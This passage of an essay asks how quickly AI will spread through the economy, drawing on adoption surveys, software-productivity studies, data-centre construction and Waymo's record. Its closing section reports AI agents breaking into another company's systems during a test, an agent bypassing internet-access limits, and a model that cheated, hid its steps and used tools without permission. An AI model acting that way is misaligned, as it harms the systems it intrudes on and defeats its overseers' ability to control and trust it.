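Part of this argument can be tested before robots can replace factory workers, because its first stage needs only AI, cameras and people. If factories that let AI direct their workers raised output by only 20 percent, the estimate of a tenfold increase would look far too high. Later, the argument would fail if robots could do most factory work but their number still took five or six years to double, or if their cost stopped falling as production grew.

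### Fast but not instant

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects very capable AI soon but doesn't expect it to transform everything at once. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that even a very intelligent system has to wait for experiments, for data nobody has collected, and for laws and habits to change. He still thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

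He applied the same view to business in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He said that AI's abilities were growing exponentially and that its use in the economy was also growing fast, more quickly than that of any earlier technology but not instantly. Large companies took longer than start-ups to adopt new tools because they had to get them past their legal and security departments. He also said that uncertainty about adoption holds back construction, because an AI company has to order data centres long before it knows how many customers it will have, and it can go bankrupt if they arrive even a year later than it expected.

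Amodei sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but he also sees the delays in his customers' firms first-hand. His position illustrates Sarma and colleagues' point that someone can expect AGI soon and still expect a delay before it changes the economy. His view is hard to refute because "fast" could mean three years or fifteen. The clearest evidence against it would be if AI's abilities kept growing quickly while its share of the work in large companies stayed flat for several years.

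A joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025 set out where the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" camps agree. Both thought AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would behave like a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI. They agreed that such a system might not arrive this decade, and that current AI might pass most existing tests while still failing at everyday tasks. Both wanted more transparency from AI companies and thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

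Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies both developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree with Kokotajlo and his co-authors about how quickly it would be deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis depends on a delay in deployment, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect to be shorter because strong AGI would do much of the deployment itself.

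## What AI deployment looks like so far

Nobody has built the strong AGI that the two camps disagree about, so the record covers only weaker systems. It is still useful evidence, because if old habits and procedures slow the spread of AI, or existing networks speed it up, those effects should already be visible with the AI that exists.

AI deployment looks very different if we count how many people use AI than if we measure how much they use it, what they produce with it, or how fast companies can build the data centres it runs on.

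### How many people use AI

ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to OpenAI announcements listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The latest figure is about a fifth of the world's internet users. The app reached a billion monthly users in three years, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). This growth supports the view that existing networks and devices will make AI spread quickly.

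OpenAI had still expected to reach a billion weekly users about seven months sooner. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from just over 1 billion to 1.2 billion within about two months in autumn 2026. That is too fast to fit a logistic curve through the figures for February 2025 (400 million), October 2025 and autumn 2026, which levels off at about 1.3 billion and would mean that ChatGPT has almost finished spreading. Google's competing Gemini app has a billion monthly users, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, so even if ChatGPT were near its ceiling, AI as a whole might not be.

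### How many firms use AI

The best figures on AI use by American firms come from the Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since November 2025, the Bureau has asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

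If every firm eventually adopts AI, the logistic formula turns these two readings, 0.88 years apart, into a diffusion time:

k = [ln(0.246/0.754) − ln(0.173/0.827)] / 0.88 ≈ 0.50 a year

Δt = 4.4 / 0.50 ≈ 9 years

With a Δt of 30 years, the same rise would have taken three years instead of less than one. At the measured rate, half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033.

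The estimate is sensitive to the period measured and the assumed ceiling, though. The readings from November to early May give a Δt of about 14 years, and those from May to early October give about 6, because adoption sped up. If only half of firms ever adopt AI, the readings for the whole period give a Δt of between 6 and 7 years.

A year earlier, the same survey seemed to show that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work, estimated from the Census answers, had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent. The Bureau was then asking only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for marketing or accounts. We can't join the old series to the new one, but the new one has risen steadily enough that the stall now looks like a pause or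 a statistical blip.

The Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the first results with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes fell to 24.2 percent, then was 25.0 percent two weeks later. The calculation above therefore stops at the last survey with the old wording.

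Other measures give much higher figures:

- Large firms use AI more than small ones. By early October 2026 about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 23 percent of those with fewer than ten, according to Willison's averages of six surveys.
- Weighting firms by their number of employees therefore raises the total. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption in the winter of 2025–26 at 18 percent of firms, but 32 percent once firms count in proportion to their workforce.
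- More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure rests on the spending records of customers of Ramp, a company that issues business payment cards, and they may not be typical.
- In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

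People can therefore argue that AI is spreading slowly or quickly, depending on whether they cite a quarter of firms or two-thirds. The Census series is the most useful for measuring speed because the Bureau asked a representative sample the same question for almost a year.

### How much firms use it

A firm counts as an AI user in the Census survey if one employee asked a chatbot to draft a letter in the past two weeks. The nine-year Δt therefore measures how fast firms first try AI rather than how fast they reorganise around it, which is the step that took factories so long.

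For the same reason, we can't directly compare nine years with the 32 years for electric drive in American factories. The factory figure is based on the share of mechanical power that came from electric motors. A count of factories that owned at least one motor would have risen sooner. A fair comparison would use something like the share of work in which people rely on AI.

Evidence suggests that this share is small. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms in the Census data that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

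Far more small businesses use AI than have fully integrated it into their core operations. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small-business owners. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), the share using AI rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2026, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it. Owners who sought out a training programme are probably keener on new tools than most, so the figures for all small businesses are likely to be lower.

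Narayanan and Kapoor would expect wide but shallow use, and so would Patel, so we can't tell from these surveys whether the cause is slow-changing firms or the limits of current models. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms used AI more, which is weak evidence that old ways of working hold some firms back, but younger firms also do different kinds of work.

### A company that told its programmers to double their output

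AI deployment is furthest along in software, so the earliest evidence of what happens when a firm uses AI heavily comes from there. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

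*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target only in the tenth month.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Some of those coworkers never used AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with developers who had not yet started, put the average increase at roughly 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. They think those methods understate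 an effect that grows with use.

In a study by He and colleagues, developers produced about 12 percent more as soon as they started using AI, and the gain grew over many months of use. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that a technology's benefits depend on people's experience with it. But the developers gained that experience in months, whereas toolmakers needed decades to adapt their machines to electric motors. AI models also improved during the study, and the researchers could not separate the effect of those improvements from that of the developers' learning.

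Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, though the latter gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Electric motors likewise spread more easily to new factories than to old ones. AI can sometimes replace old code, as it did for Bun, but most old code lacks tests as thorough as Bun's.

The extra code also created a bottleneck in code review, because the company had about three times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It responded by handing much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented on fewer of the changes they did review. The company reorganised an important part of its work in less than a year, which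 supports the view that AI can speed up its own adoption.

It is harder to judge whether the company reorganised well. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues had no data on system failures or on how easy the new code will be to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so the researchers think its gains are closer to an upper bound than to the average.

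### More code, but few more releases

A pull request is worth little until it becomes part of a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several points between writing code and releasing a finished version. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, changed their output by these factors:

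| What they produced | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and very large if either can do the other's job.

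An elasticity of 0.25 is low enough to put a tight limit on the gains. Suppose that AI-written code X and human effort H matter equally, and that both start at 1. Output is then:

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI doubles X while people work no harder, output rises by 21 percent. If AI makes X unlimited, output rises by only 26 percent, because it still depends on the same amount of human effort. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any similar weights would also cap the gain.

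Some evidence suggests, however, that these bottlenecks can ease as tools improve. Developers who used only autocomplete made 10 percent more releases, while those who used all the tools, which span about four years, made 30 percent more. Agents can take over some of the later stages as well as writing the code, so each generation of tools leaves less for people to do.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. Developers have launched more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study covers mostly public code and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

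### Profits and productivity

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. By comparison, total factor productivity in American factories grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

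The consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey had a similar result. According to Fullstory's summary in *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work, and 44 percent said it was scaling AI across the whole organisation, up from 38 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent said AI had raised operating profit, almost the same share as in the previous survey.

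These results favour a slow forecast, at least for the next few years, but they don't show that the gains will stay small. Executives are giving impressions, and few can measure one tool's effect on their firm's productivity. Firms still training staff and rewriting procedures could also be at the bottom of a J-curve, where costs come before benefits. Competition could keep profits flat even if AI helped, because firms that all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers. A survey of American factories in 1910 would have found much the same results, but so would a survey of factories that had adopted a technology that never paid off.

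### Data centres, money and electricity

AI companies have had no trouble raising money to build. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. That is roughly 2.3 percent of American national output. During the Railway Mania, British railway investment rose from 2.4 percent of national output in 1845 to a peak of 7.3 percent in 1847. To match that peak share, the four companies would have to spend around $2.3 trillion a year.

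The comparison is rough because the four firms spend some of this money abroad and some on things other than AI, and the total excludes other large builders such as Oracle and xAI. Railways that ruined their first investors could still carry trains decades later, but AI chips may be out of date within about five years. If demand arrives late, the chips will lose most of their value, while the buildings and power connections will keep much of theirs.

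AI data centres can be built very quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it put 100,000 chips into operation in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. By September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ranked the company's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch estimates that sites of around a gigawatt take between one and nearly four years from the start of construction. American nuclear reactors of about the same power took nine years on average.

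Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years longer than building it and getting the chips, so electricity has become the part of AI construction that holds back the rest. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy warned developers in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, that connecting a large new site might take up to seven years. A company can avoid the wait by generating its own power, as xAI did, but then it needs turbines, fuel and emissions permits.

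So far this has not stopped AI from reaching more than a billion people. But a hundred million AI workers might need 100 gigawatts, which would take more than a hundred sites the size of Colossus 2. The building record therefore supports a forecast of fast deployment for light use, and slower deployment for AI doing a large share of the world's work.

### Forty years of self-driving cars

Chatbots are too new to show how AI spreads over decades, but self-driving cars have a longer record. In the mid-1980s Carnegie Mellon University built a van called Navlab that could steer itself slowly, and by 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van that drove itself on an empty motorway at over 90 km/h. In 1995 a later Navlab car steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals.

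The remaining 2 percent took most of the work. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could complete a desert course of about 140 miles without a driver. The best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a course with traffic on mock city streets. Google hired many of the engineers from these races for a project it started in 2009, which later became Waymo. In 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

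Waymo's driverless taxi service has grown quickly in the last two years. It was running in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, after starting in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on a single day (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It had about 4,000 cars by then and reportedly wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

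These are still small numbers for a country with over 250 million household vehicles. If Waymo met that target and its fleet kept growing fivefold every 14 months, the fleet would need more than six years from now to reach a tenth of that number. A taxi carries more people in a day than a private car, so Waymo could change how Americans travel with a smaller fleet than that. But it doesn't yet use its cars very efficiently. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but its cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove.

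Self-driving cars are still far from widespread about forty years after the first prototypes, already longer than the median of 32 years that Gross and colleagues found. Narayanan and Kapoor use them to argue for a slow forecast, and they seem at first to be the best evidence for one. Crashes have set the industry back. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

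Yet for most of those forty years nobody had a car that could drive safely by itself, so there was nothing to deploy. Patel could reasonably count that time as evidence for his own view that AI spreads slowly when it can't do the whole job. The years since 2020 are a better test of deployment speed, because Waymo had a working service by then. Waymo took six years to expand from one metropolitan area to thirteen, and more than half a decade to put 4,000 cars on the road. It has to buy and equip the cars, and each city needs depots, maps, tests and often permission, whereas OpenAI could add hundreds of millions of users in that time without setting up in each city.

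### Pauses for safety

AI companies have also slowed themselves down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. In September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training again for its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

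At the end of that month it also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TVN24, the model strayed from its instructions too often and tended to cheat. It did not always disclose its steps, and it sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when that was risky.

None of this visibly slowed the spread of AI. The day after OpenAI dropped Astra, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as advanced, cost a fifth as much and followed instructions better. ChatGPT gained its latest 200 million weekly users in about the same months. The pauses applied to models that customers did not have yet, so firms could keep using the ones they had. The accident at Three Mile Island, by contrast, also delayed reactors that utilities were already building.

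How much such pauses matter depends on which forecast is right. A delay of a few weeks or months makes little difference if firms need ten years to reorganise around AI. It matters more if a capable enough model could start work almost anywhere at once, because the model would then be the last remaining obstacle to deployment. Astra's faults are also a problem for this second forecast, because an employer can't hand a job to a drop-in worker that hides what it is doing, however capable it is.
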